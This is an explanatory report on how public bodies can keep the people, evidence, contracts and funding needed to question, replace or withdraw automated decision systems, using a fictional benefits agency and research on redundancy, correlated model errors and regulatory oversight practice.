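# Keeping the Capacity to Question, Replace or Withdraw Automated Systems in Public Bodies

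## What does it mean to keep the capacity to question, replace or withdraw an automated system?

An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, that makes or shapes decisions about people or cases. Public bodies use such systems where they have many cases to decide under written rules. A benefits office may run software that reads an application, compares the declared income with tax records and sets the monthly payment. An examination authority may put teachers' estimates and a school's past results into a statistical model that produces each pupil's grade. A tax office may rank returns by how likely they are to contain errors. Inspectors still make the decisions, but they open only the returns near the top of the ranking.

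A public body that adopts an automated system tends to reorganise around it. Caseworkers retire or move to other posts, the supplier stores the case files in its own format, and managers learn how the system is performing from reports that the system produces. Each step may be sensible, but after some years the body can be legally in charge of software that it cannot check, replace or switch off without harming the people it serves. Retained capacity means the people, procedures, evidence, contracts and money that let the body question, replace or withdraw the system in practice. A standby copy of the software does not count, because it would repeat any mistaken rule in the original.

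A fictional agency pays a single benefit and uses software from an outside supplier to make 100,000 decisions a year on who qualifies and for how much. A caseworker would need 30 minutes for each decision, so doing the same work without the software would take 50,000 hours a year. That is about 31 full-time caseworkers, if each spends 1,600 hours a year on cases.

### Three capacities and their lookalikes

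The capacity to question is the ability to find out that a system is wrong and to make someone with authority respond. Suppose the agency's software treats student loans as income and turns away people it should pay. To detect the error, the agency needs evidence from outside the software, such as a sample of files that caseworkers have decided afresh. Someone who can order a change must then respond. If analysts report the error in memos that no director has to read, the agency has only the first part of this capacity.

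An agency has the capacity to replace a system if it can move the work to another system or supplier within a stated time and at a cost it can bear. The limits on time and cost matter because almost any software can be replaced with enough of both. The agency must be able to export its case files in a format that another supplier's software can read. Its own staff must know the benefit rules well enough to specify a successor, and it will probably have to pay two suppliers during the changeover.

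The capacity to withdraw a system is the ability to stop using it and still provide the service at an acceptable level. The agency's software makes roughly 1,900 decisions a week. If the agency switched it off with only five caseworkers left who knew the rules, they would make about 300. That is acceptable if it covers the minimum service, which is the work that must continue during a stoppage. Three hundred decisions a week might cover new applicants with no other income, while existing claimants stay on last year's rate.

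Legal authority is easy to mistake for any of these. The agency's contract may give it the right to audit the software, the right to terminate on six months' notice and the power to suspend at once. Legislation may add duties of its own. The agency needs this authority, because an analyst who finds the loan error cannot lawfully change the payment rules herself. But authority takes little effort to keep and does not fade with disuse. A termination clause will be unchanged in year eight, though by then the last caseworker who could decide a claim from the file may have left.

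A record of having acted is also misleading because an agency's capacity can change. An agency that changed supplier seven years ago showed only that it could do so with the staff, data and contract it had then. An agency that has never suspended its software may still be able to do so if its caseworkers rehearsed the manual procedure last spring.

### Named, funded and tested

A capacity is named when a particular post or unit is responsible for it. A minister who wants to know why nobody re-decided any files this quarter may get an answer from the head of the unit whose job it was, but she won't get one from "the agency" as a whole.

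A capacity is funded when it has a budget line that survives the savings promised by automation. Keeping that line is the difficult part. The business case for the agency's software may well have counted all 50,000 hours as saved, but a manual fallback, a tested procedure by which trained staff do the work without the system, needs some of those hours. Each caseworker the agency keeps for it therefore appears in the accounts as a saving that was not made. Unless the business case set those posts aside from the start, they are an obvious target for cuts in a bad year.

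An organisation can lose the ability to explain, contest or repair its decisions and reports while it keeps producing them, perhaps better than before. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls this "capacity dissolution" and argues that the continued output makes the loss hard to see. The idea is broader than deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task because a machine does it for them. On Yao's account, capacity can dissolve even while a few specialists keep the skill, if nobody else can mount an effective challenge. The loss accumulates because each successful delegation can remove another chance to practise. Yao proposes that the organisation maintain human capacity as part of the system, by giving newcomers hard cases, giving experienced staff time for borderline ones, and recording where human judgment corrected the software. The argument is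 conceptual, and Yao does not measure any actual loss.

A short test of each capacity is to ask the agency who would do the work, with what money, within what time, and when they last tried it. For withdrawal, the agency might reply that the head of casework would run the manual procedure within five working days, with twelve trained staff paid from a protected continuity budget, and that they last ran it for a full day in March. If the agency instead cites the suspension clause and the dedication of its workforce, it has answered none of the four questions. The agency can also test its capacity to question the system by placing a few deliberately wrong decisions among reviewers' files and timing how long a director takes to respond.

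### Being able to decide and being able to act

In *Who Can Change Course?*, a preprint that reviews 72 works, Tran (2026) reaches a similar position through the debate on "AI sovereignty", which is about how far states control the AI they depend on. Tran argues that inventories of national assets such as chips, data centres and domestic models don't show who can revise a decision to deploy a system, and proposes two concepts to fill this gap.

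Authoritative corrigibility is an institution's capacity to answer a substantiated challenge with a decision that can change practice. It requires a way to record evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical powers to carry out that response. An advisory panel is not enough if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. An institution that hears a challenge and keeps its system can still meet these requirements, provided it documents its reasons and safeguards and can revise the decision later.

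Retained option value is an institution's practical ability to change course after it has committed resources. This may include modifying the system, moving to another provider, going back to a lower-technology process, or ending the application while continuing the underlying service. Tran uses the term qualitatively and does not assign it a monetary value.

The ability to question an automated system is separate from the ability to replace or withdraw it, and a public body needs both to correct mistakes reliably. In one hypothetical hospital, an oversight committee has the power to suspend a system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. Giving the committee more powers would not create a fallback. In a second hospital, migrating to a different system would be technically straightforward, but no responsible body has to consider a substantiated challenge to the current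 one, and a better data export would not change that.

Authoritative corrigibility corresponds to the part of the capacity to question that involves responding to errors. Tran covers noticing and remembering errors under separate conditions. Retained option value covers both replacement and withdrawal, which are worth separating for a public body because it may be capable of one but not the other. The fictional agency could replace its system but not withdraw it if five suppliers were competing for the contract and it had no caseworkers left. The reverse would be true if it had thirty caseworkers but a database that nobody could export.

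Tran ranks a tested export or migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as better evidence that an agency can replace a system than a list of alternative vendors or a contractual right to terminate. Leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, and training staff on new tools. A trial migration tests whether the agency can do these things, which a termination clause does not, and even a failed trial shows the agency what it has to repair. A trial is still only partial evidence, since moving 500 files in a quiet month differs from moving every file in a crisis. Tran therefore considers an alternative feasible only relative to a specified decision, an acceptable level of service, the available resources and a time horizon.

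The preprint also distinguishes having a capacity from using it. An institution may keep a credible way to correct a system for years without an incident that calls for it. It may also change suppliers because of a price shock or a budget cut rather than because anyone found a fault.

There is a small piece of mathematics in the paper that bears on funding. Tran proposes that the stock of retained capability in a given service, *C*, changes over time according to

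d*C*/d*t* = *χI* − *D*

where *I* is the rate at which opportunities to gain capability arrive, *χ* is the fraction of them (between 0 and 1) that the institution converts into something it keeps, and *D* is the rate of loss. A training course may contribute to *I*. If the trained team later carries out an independent evaluation, that is evidence of conversion, and if the team disperses when the project ends, the loss belongs in *D*. Tran estimates none of the quantities. Even so, the form of the equation has a consequence for budgets: as long as *D* is above zero, the stock stays level only if *χI* keeps matching it. A one-off grant to "build capacity" at the launch of a system therefore buys something that runs down.

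Tran says that nobody has tested whether the framework's proposed conditions are necessary or sufficient, or whether one can substitute for another. Tran chose the sources purposively, and no complete record of the search survives. In comparing the United States, China and France, Tran found much fuller documentation of resources and formal arrangements than of any particular challenge followed through to a correction. The concepts are useful for identifying what a public body lacks, but the preprint has no data on whether bodies that meet all the conditions make fewer mistakes or mistakes that last less long.

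### Collingridge on decisions that stay open to correction

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, set out the underlying idea long before the present debate, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He started from what he called the dilemma of control, which Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains with Collingridge's own example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the leaded petrol. By the time the harm was plain, change had become slow and expensive because so much else depended on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law-review article, stresses that change also becomes politically difficult because the technology has by then acquired constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

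Collingridge advised people to favour decisions that are easy to correct rather than rely on better forecasting, which he thought would not solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct, in his sense, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. A public body therefore needs the capacity to question a system to discover mistakes, and the capacities to replace and withdraw it to undo them. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, also draw out the term "control cost", meaning the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, since a body that has invested little in a choice loses little by abandoning it. For the agency, that would favour a short contract for one type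 of claim over a ten-year contract for all types, even at a higher price per decision.

He treated making correctable decisions, choosing controllable systems and keeping options open as three descriptions of the same policy, and acknowledged that a high degree of any of them is usually expensive. Croy uses that admission to criticize the policy. He argues that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice to keep decisions correctable comes with no guidance on how much to spend. The certainty that some mistakes will happen does not show that they will be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy adds that decisions open options as well as closing them, so the number of desirable options is what matters, and identifying those also requires some ability to predict.

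The objection is sound against Collingridge's general claim, but it has less force against a benefits agency, which can predict more than a car maker could in 1908. The agency knows how many decisions it makes, how long each takes by hand and what a caseworker earns, so it can estimate the cost of a fallback within a reasonable margin. It cannot predict how often the software will fail badly or how long a failure will last, and Croy's point still holds there. Croy concludes that predictions can be more or less reliable, and that the alternatives under development should always include some correctable ones.

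Genus and Stirling find a different gap in Collingridge's work. He wanted the people affected by a technology to help scrutinise it, but he did not say how to identify them or how they could exert influence against more powerful interests. He did warn that dogmatism flourishes where scrutiny is light or where those doing it cannot form an independent view. His account leaves open what would make a supplier, or the agency itself, attend to a complaint.

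### Hirschman on exit and complaint

The economist Albert Hirschman had worked on that problem ten years earlier in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), whose central idea grew out of the troubles of Nigeria's public railways. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) restates the idea for a dictionary of economics. People in an unsatisfactory relationship can leave it (exit) or try to improve it by saying what is wrong (voice). Exit is forceful but uninformative, since customers who leave seldom explain why. Voice provides that explanation, but it takes effort, and people who complain may suffer for it. When the relationship serves a vital function, people can exit only if they can get the same thing elsewhere.

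The two can reinforce each other. A supplier has more reason to act on complaints from an important customer that could credibly leave, and Hirschman suggests that an implicit threat of exit between independent firms may matter as much as a superior's sanctions within one organisation. Suppose the fictional agency, which is an important customer, reports the student-loan error. If the supplier knows that nobody at the agency can export the files, it can leave the correction until last. If the agency completed a trial migration in the autumn, the same report is likely to get a quicker answer, and the agency may never need to leave. Part of the value of being able to replace a system is therefore that it helps the agency get errors corrected without replacing it.

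Claimants are in a different position, because no other office pays the benefit. Voice is their only option, and whether it works depends on what the agency can do in response. Yao observes that an opt-out is only nominal if it brings delay, worse service or suspicion. A right to a human decision is nominal in this sense if the agency has five caseworkers and an eleven-month waiting list. The state of the fallback also affects how officials treat complaints. A director who knows that suspending the software would stop payments to thousands of households has a strong motive to treat each report of error as an isolated case, while one whose staff could do the work manually for a month is freer to investigate.

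Hirschman also warns that actual exit can weaken voice. When the parents best able to press for improvement move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people who might have repaired them. Similarly, an agency that can easily change supplier may leave after a bad year without finding out what went wrong. If the loan error came from the agency's own specification, the new supplier will build it in again. An agency replacing a system therefore needs the capacity to question it. It also needs the capacity to withdraw it, because a late migration is much less dangerous when caseworkers can handle the urgent claims in the meantime.

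In practice, the three capacities often depend on the same few people. The caseworkers who can decide a claim without the software can also check it by re-deciding a sample of files, and they know the rules well enough to tell a new supplier what to build. This costs less than keeping three separate teams, but one round of redundancies in the casework unit can remove all three capacities, even though the audit right, the termination clause and the power to suspend stay in force.

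## How does this capacity differ from ordinary redundancy?

In ordinary redundancy, duplicate components do the same job to the same specification, and one takes over when another fails. This is a proven way to keep a service running, and a second copy of an agency's software would cost much less to keep than its caseworkers. But redundancy offers little protection when the software runs as designed and produces wrong decisions.

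### Landau's defence of duplication

Administrative reformers have often treated two offices doing one job as waste. Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, argued against that view in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with an airliner making an emergency landing because of a rudder problem. The pilot later told Landau that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and attributed its reliability to that redundancy.

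The mathematics came from John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, as STLE's *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems* recounts. He found that a redundant system could be more reliable than its parts. In Landau's summary, which Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes, arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability. Brooker (2023) gives the formula for computer servers. If each of *N* servers is available for a fraction *A* of the time, and any one of them can carry the load, the availability of the whole service is

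*A*<sub>system</sub> = 1 − (1 − *A*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose the fictional agency's server is up 99% of the time, and so down for about 88 hours a year. Adding a second server of the same quality cuts the expected downtime to less than one hour, provided, as Brooker notes, that the two fail independently. This kind of redundancy protects against a component that stops working, such as a failed disk or a flooded office. The failure is usually obvious, and the spare does exactly what the original did.

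Landau also claimed that duplication helps an organisation find its mistakes. In an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts", he wrote, "error could not be detected". He wanted agencies to follow several competing strategies in parallel and separately, so that officials could compare the results. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this argument to the F-35 fighter, where a decades-long commitment to one programme left the Pentagon with no alternative to compare it with. The strategies must differ for this to work, so a second copy of the agency's software would not serve the purpose.

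### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure is a fault that disables or misleads the main component and its backup together. Reliability engineers estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. Let each of two units fail with probability *p*, and let *β* be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause affecting both. Each unit then fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − *β*)*p*, and the chance that both do so by coincidence is the square of that. The shared cause disables both with probability *βp*. Adding the two gives

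P(both fail) = ((1 − *β*)*p*)² + *βp*

The sum counts twice the rare event in which both things happen, but for small *p* the difference is negligible.

If *p* is 1% and the units fail independently, *β* is 0 and both fail 1 time in 10,000. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, *β* is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.0081% + 0.1%, or about 11 in 10,000. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of that risk. A third identical unit hardly helps, because it turns the square into a cube but leaves *βp* unchanged, so all three still fail about 10 times in 10,000. The agency would do better to lower *β*, for instance by giving the second server its own power supply.

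An error in the shared specification puts *β* at 1. The squared term disappears and the risk is the same as with one unit: *p*, the share of cases in which the rule produces a wrong result. If the student-loan rule gets 1% of the agency's 100,000 yearly decisions wrong, the standby server would get the same 1,000 wrong, and so would a tenth server. The service would stay fully available, so nothing would trigger the switch to the backup, and switching would not help.

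### Programs written separately

Spares help a great deal with hardware because it wears out at random. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion does not follow immediately for software, whose failures come from its design. The obvious way to lower *β* for software is to have different people write it. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program from one specification, without consulting each other. A voter runs every version on each input and takes the majority's output. The method relies on the versions failing independently.

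Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. They had reason to doubt it. People tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and an aircraft had recently crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

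Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 127, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Many of the shared faults were in the geometry. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero degrees, but forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They limited their conclusion to this one application and allowed that a larger number of versions might still reach a required level of reliability.

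Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs in different languages and from different suppliers shared failures. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

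Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 cases, and groups of three on an average of 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst group on 419. A group of three fails only when at least two of its members do, so voting removed the mistakes that one program made alone but kept those that programs shared. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all the versions, that share fell below 30%.

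### The same mistake from different models

In those experiments the models wrote programs. A public body may also use language models to read files or answer questions about the rules, and may use a second supplier's model to check the first model's work. That check is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Random choice is a low baseline, since people are also drawn to tempting wrong options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*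 (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, while earlier research put the figure among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Law is closer to the work of a benefits office. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model at 0.905, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote gave weak models as much weight as strong ones, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, because they depended on documents the models did not receive. Administrative law was one of the two areas where the models did worst.

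Better models do not remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

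*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and *ρ* = 0.56, the result is about 1.4. Less capable models made more independent errors. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the combined vote was still less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (0.915 against 0.933). A buyer who chooses a checker for its independence may therefore have to accept a weaker one. Unanimity can mislead too: *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that many of the high-risk errors in groups of three medical models were unanimous.

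These figures give a rough estimate for the fictional agency. Suppose two suppliers' models each decide 8% of its 100,000 yearly cases wrongly, and the agency investigates whenever they disagree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 640 cases, and the comparison would catch 92% of the first model's 8,000 mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 4,800, and the comparison would catch about 40%. Benefit claims differ from the test questions that Hossain and colleagues used, so the agency would have to measure the correlation on its own files. Even at 40%, the second supplier may be worth paying for, because the comparison would find about 3,200 of the first model's errors. It would also produce about 6,500 disagreements a year, and resolving them at 30 minutes each would take two full-time caseworkers who know the rules.

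The estimate leaves out the student-loan error. That error is in the agency's own specification, so a second supplier that follows the specification will reproduce it even if its model is very different.

Engineers who compare two programs also decide in advance what happens when the results differ. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. Stopping the trains is safe, at least for a while. A benefits office has no equivalent safe state. If a claimant's payment stops while two models conflict, the claimant may be unable to pay the rent, so someone has to decide the case.

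### How a backup can add risk

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this reasoning. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he argued that extra components can introduce a common-mode error, because parts of a complex system that are designed to be independent may not be independent in fact. For example, a new guard may turn out to be an insider who helps the thieves. Sagan also described social shirking, in which people do less because they expect someone else to do the job, and overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes greater risks.

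Landau's comparison with aircraft is limited because an agency may shirk when another can do the same job, whereas a rudder works the same way whether or not the plane has other controls. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) similarly criticises earlier work on duplicated agencies for taking their behaviour as given. In Ting's model, the agencies choose how much effort to make and may want different policies from the politician who assigns the task.

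All three mechanisms could operate in the fictional agency. A second model that reads claimants' files creates another route for a data leak. Caseworkers who know that it checks every decision may read the files less carefully. Overcompensation is the greatest danger to retained capacity, because a director may treat the second model as a reason to close the casework unit. The agency would then have more redundancy, but it could not withdraw the two models because nobody would be able to decide a claim without them. The models would also be likely to share many of their mistakes.

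The evidence for these effects is limited. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but the results depend on the simulation's assumptions. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan acknowledges, not that more guards would bring no benefit. Likewise, the agency can buy a second model, provided it does not treat the purchase as a way to save money on caseworkers.

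### Four hard cases

A standby server provides only redundancy. If the main server fails on payment day, the standby keeps payments on time, but it doesn't help the agency question the software or move to another supplier. Its value in an outage also depends on *β*, the share of failures that affect both servers. A faulty update installed on the two machines the same night, for example, will stop them both.

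A second supplier whose product runs on the same underlying model is harder to classify. If the first supplier goes bankrupt or doubles its price, the second may be able to take over, so the second contract adds to the agency's capacity to replace the first product. But it gives no protection if the developer withdraws the shared model, and it is almost useless as a check on the first product. The agency may not know that the two products are related. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public statement connecting them. The agency could ask both suppliers which model they use. It could also test both products on files that caseworkers have already decided and count how often they make the same mistake.

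Suppose the agency keeps paper forms for a two-day outage. The front desk hands them out, staff type in the answers when the software returns, and the software decides the claims. The agency can therefore keep accepting applications during the outage. At 1,900 decisions a week, two lost days leave a backlog of about 760 claims, which the software can clear quickly. If the agency suspended the software for three months because of the loan error, nearly 25,000 claims would pile up, and the forms would not help staff decide them. The forms become part of a manual fallback only if trained caseworkers can work out the payment from a completed form.

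The agency might instead have a validation team that re-decides a sample of files each month but has no power to stop anything. The team is not redundancy, because it cannot take over the work when the software fails. It is more likely to find the loan error than a second copy of the software would be. But unless a director has to answer its reports, the team gives the agency only the first part of the capacity to question.

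### Where the two overlap

Some safety systems combine both ideas. *Airbus FCS* (Sommerville, 2004) describes flight controls with several computers and actuators, so that losing one does not mean losing control of the aircraft. The controls also have a direct mode, in which the pilot's commands reach the control surfaces without passing through a computer. The extra computers are redundancy, while the direct mode lets the pilot withdraw the automation and keep flying, but only if the pilot can still fly without it. The pilot in Landau's story relied on something similar when he landed using his skill and the remaining controls rather than a spare rudder.

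The agency's caseworkers also serve both purposes, because they check the software and can decide urgent claims during an outage, as a spare component would. As checkers, they are only partly independent of the software. If they learned the benefit rules from its screens, they will probably count student loans as income too, and *β* for that error will be close to 1. Knight and Leveson's students worked apart and still made the same mistakes, so another person's judgment may not be independent.

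The table compares the two in their ordinary forms.

| | Redundancy | Retained capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Failure addressed | A component stops working or visibly malfunctions | The system runs as designed and decides wrongly, or the body can no longer accept its supplier or terms |
| Who triggers it | Usually an automatic monitor or a technician on call | An official with authority, acting on evidence |
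| How long it must last | Minutes to days, until the repair | Weeks to years, until the body has corrected or replaced the system, or permanently if it ends the system's use |
| How to test it | Switch off the main component and time the takeover | Plant known errors and time the response, move a sample of files to another system, and have staff decide real cases without the software |

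## Who can question a system, and what authority do they need?

People can question an automated system effectively only if they know enough to find a fault, have no reason to overlook it, and can get it corrected. US bank supervisors have explained who should challenge a bank's models, and Britain's nuclear regulator has explained what a plant operator must understand about work it buys from others. Neither was writing for benefits offices, but both describe how to meet these requirements in organisations that depend on technical work most of their managers cannot check.

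### Effective challenge in bank supervision

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). It made "effective challenge" the guiding principle for controlling the risk that these models are wrong or misused. Effective challenge means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes, so an accurate critique that changes nothing does not qualify.

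A bank's ability to challenge its models depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the people who developed the model, and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence includes technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the organisation and the support of senior managers. The staff who validate models should be able to take their findings to a higher level, and the person they report to needs enough stature to make sure someone deals with the problem. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggest that evidence of influence could be a pattern of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use.

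The supervisors did not think banks could leave this job to a model's everyday users. Users may not press for a change that looks expensive. They tend to examine only the parts of a model that affect their own results, and they seldom dispute an output that benefits them. The fictional agency would have the same problem, because its student-loan error lowers spending and a manager with a savings target has little reason to look for it.

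Validation under the 2011 guidance starts before a bank uses a model. Validators examine its design and assumptions, then monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what happened. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. Banks should also review each model at least once a year and analyse overrides, cases where staff ignore, alter or reverse the model's output. A high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision.

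A benefits agency could meet these conditions with a small validation unit. The unit would need an analyst who can read the software's specification and an experienced caseworker or lawyer who knows the benefit rules. It should not report to the director who promised savings from the software. It would need written authority to block a new release, and a deadline by which a named director must answer its findings. Each year it could list the changes it had brought about. If the list were still empty after three years, the software might be very good, or managers might be ignoring the unit's findings.

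On 17 April 2026, US supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, a change announced in the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, which it says requires expertise, independence and the organisational standing to effect change. It is looser in other ways. The supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and no longer set a minimum of one review a year. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, with suitable controls. Failure to follow the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices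 or violations of law.

The definition of a model is narrower too. It now excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Much benefits software is of that kind, including the student-loan rule. The Federal Reserve also excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because, it says, they are new and changing quickly, and it expects banks to decide on appropriate controls. An agency that copied the 2026 definition could therefore exempt both its oldest and its newest software. It would do better to decide which systems need challenge based on how much harm a wrong output could do to a claimant.

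### The intelligent customer in nuclear regulation

Effective challenge concerns critics inside an organisation, while the nuclear regulator's concept of an "intelligent customer" addresses the risk that an organisation has contracted out so much that it no longer understands what it is buying. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the concept to licensees, the companies that hold licences for nuclear sites.

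To be an intelligent customer, a licensee must be able to recognise where and when it needs work, specify that work and set suitable standards for it. It must also be able to supervise the contractor, evaluate the result and decide whether to accept it. It does not need to be able to do the detailed analysis itself. If a contractor prepares a safety case (the argument and evidence that a plant is safe), the licensee's staff must understand the case's limitations well enough to question it, and they should be able to lead its presentation to the regulator.

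These staff are part of what ONR calls the core safety capability, which is the knowledge, experience and resources that a licensee keeps within its own organisation to stay in control. Direct employment is generally the most secure source of this capability. Contractors may count if they train and work under the licensee's own arrangements, but the licensee has to ensure continuity if they leave. The designer of a new plant never counts, however long it stays involved, and the licensee needs a plan to transfer the designer's knowledge to its own staff.

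Licensees must also show which people they depend on. Each intelligent-customer role belongs to a post on the "nuclear baseline", a record of the organisation and staffing that safety requires. A vulnerability assessment identifies roles that only one person can fill and specialist contractors who would be hard to replace. The board must examine any plan that would significantly reduce the core capability, and the site licence requires the company to control staffing changes that could affect safety. ONR's reasons for this level of detail include the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which it lists among the events to which decisions about contractors directly contributed.

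To specify the software, the fictional agency's own staff would write the rule on student loans and supply worked examples with the correct payments. To supervise the supplier, they would need to know about every change to the software that could alter a decision. Before accepting a release, they would run the examples through it and refuse it if the answers were wrong. The nearest equivalent of a safety case is an explanation of how the software's rules follow from the benefit legislation. An agency lawyer or policy officer should be able to present that explanation to a tribunal without calling the supplier.

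The staffing rules might help the agency even more. If only one policy officer understood how the software calculates income, her post would appear as a vulnerability on a list like the nuclear baseline, and the agency would have to start training a successor before she retired. A finance director who wanted to cut the post would have to show the board what the agency would lose.

Nuclear licensees have an inspector who can ask to see all this, but many benefits agencies do not. The stakes also differ, and a benefits agency could not justify the same expense for every piece of software. ONR accepts a graded approach, with closer oversight for work that matters more to safety. An agency could likewise apply the full requirements only to software that can stop a payment or create a debt. Both models are professional guidance. They describe what experienced regulators look for but do not measure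 how many errors an organisation avoids by complying.

### Why a reviewer at the end is not enough

A common, cheaper arrangement is to have an official approve each output before it takes effect. If reviewers at the fictional agency spend three minutes on each decision, a tenth of the time a caseworker needs to make it by hand, the work takes 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time posts. But in three minutes a reviewer can only check whether the result looks normal. A refusal caused by the student-loan rule will look normal, because the software applies the rule to everyone in the same position.

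Even an alert reviewer can correct only individual claims. If the error affects 1,000 claims a year, each of the three reviewers will see six or seven of them a week, but none of them can change the rule, so the software will keep making the same mistake. The agency learns from their corrections only if it records the reasons and someone counts them. This is why bank supervisors treat overrides as evidence about the model.

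In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and their overrides often make decisions less accurate. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because the promise of a human check reassures the public and shifts the blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong.

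Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public, or a body that answers to it, would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Green treats human oversight as a claim that needs testing, much as bank validators treat a model.

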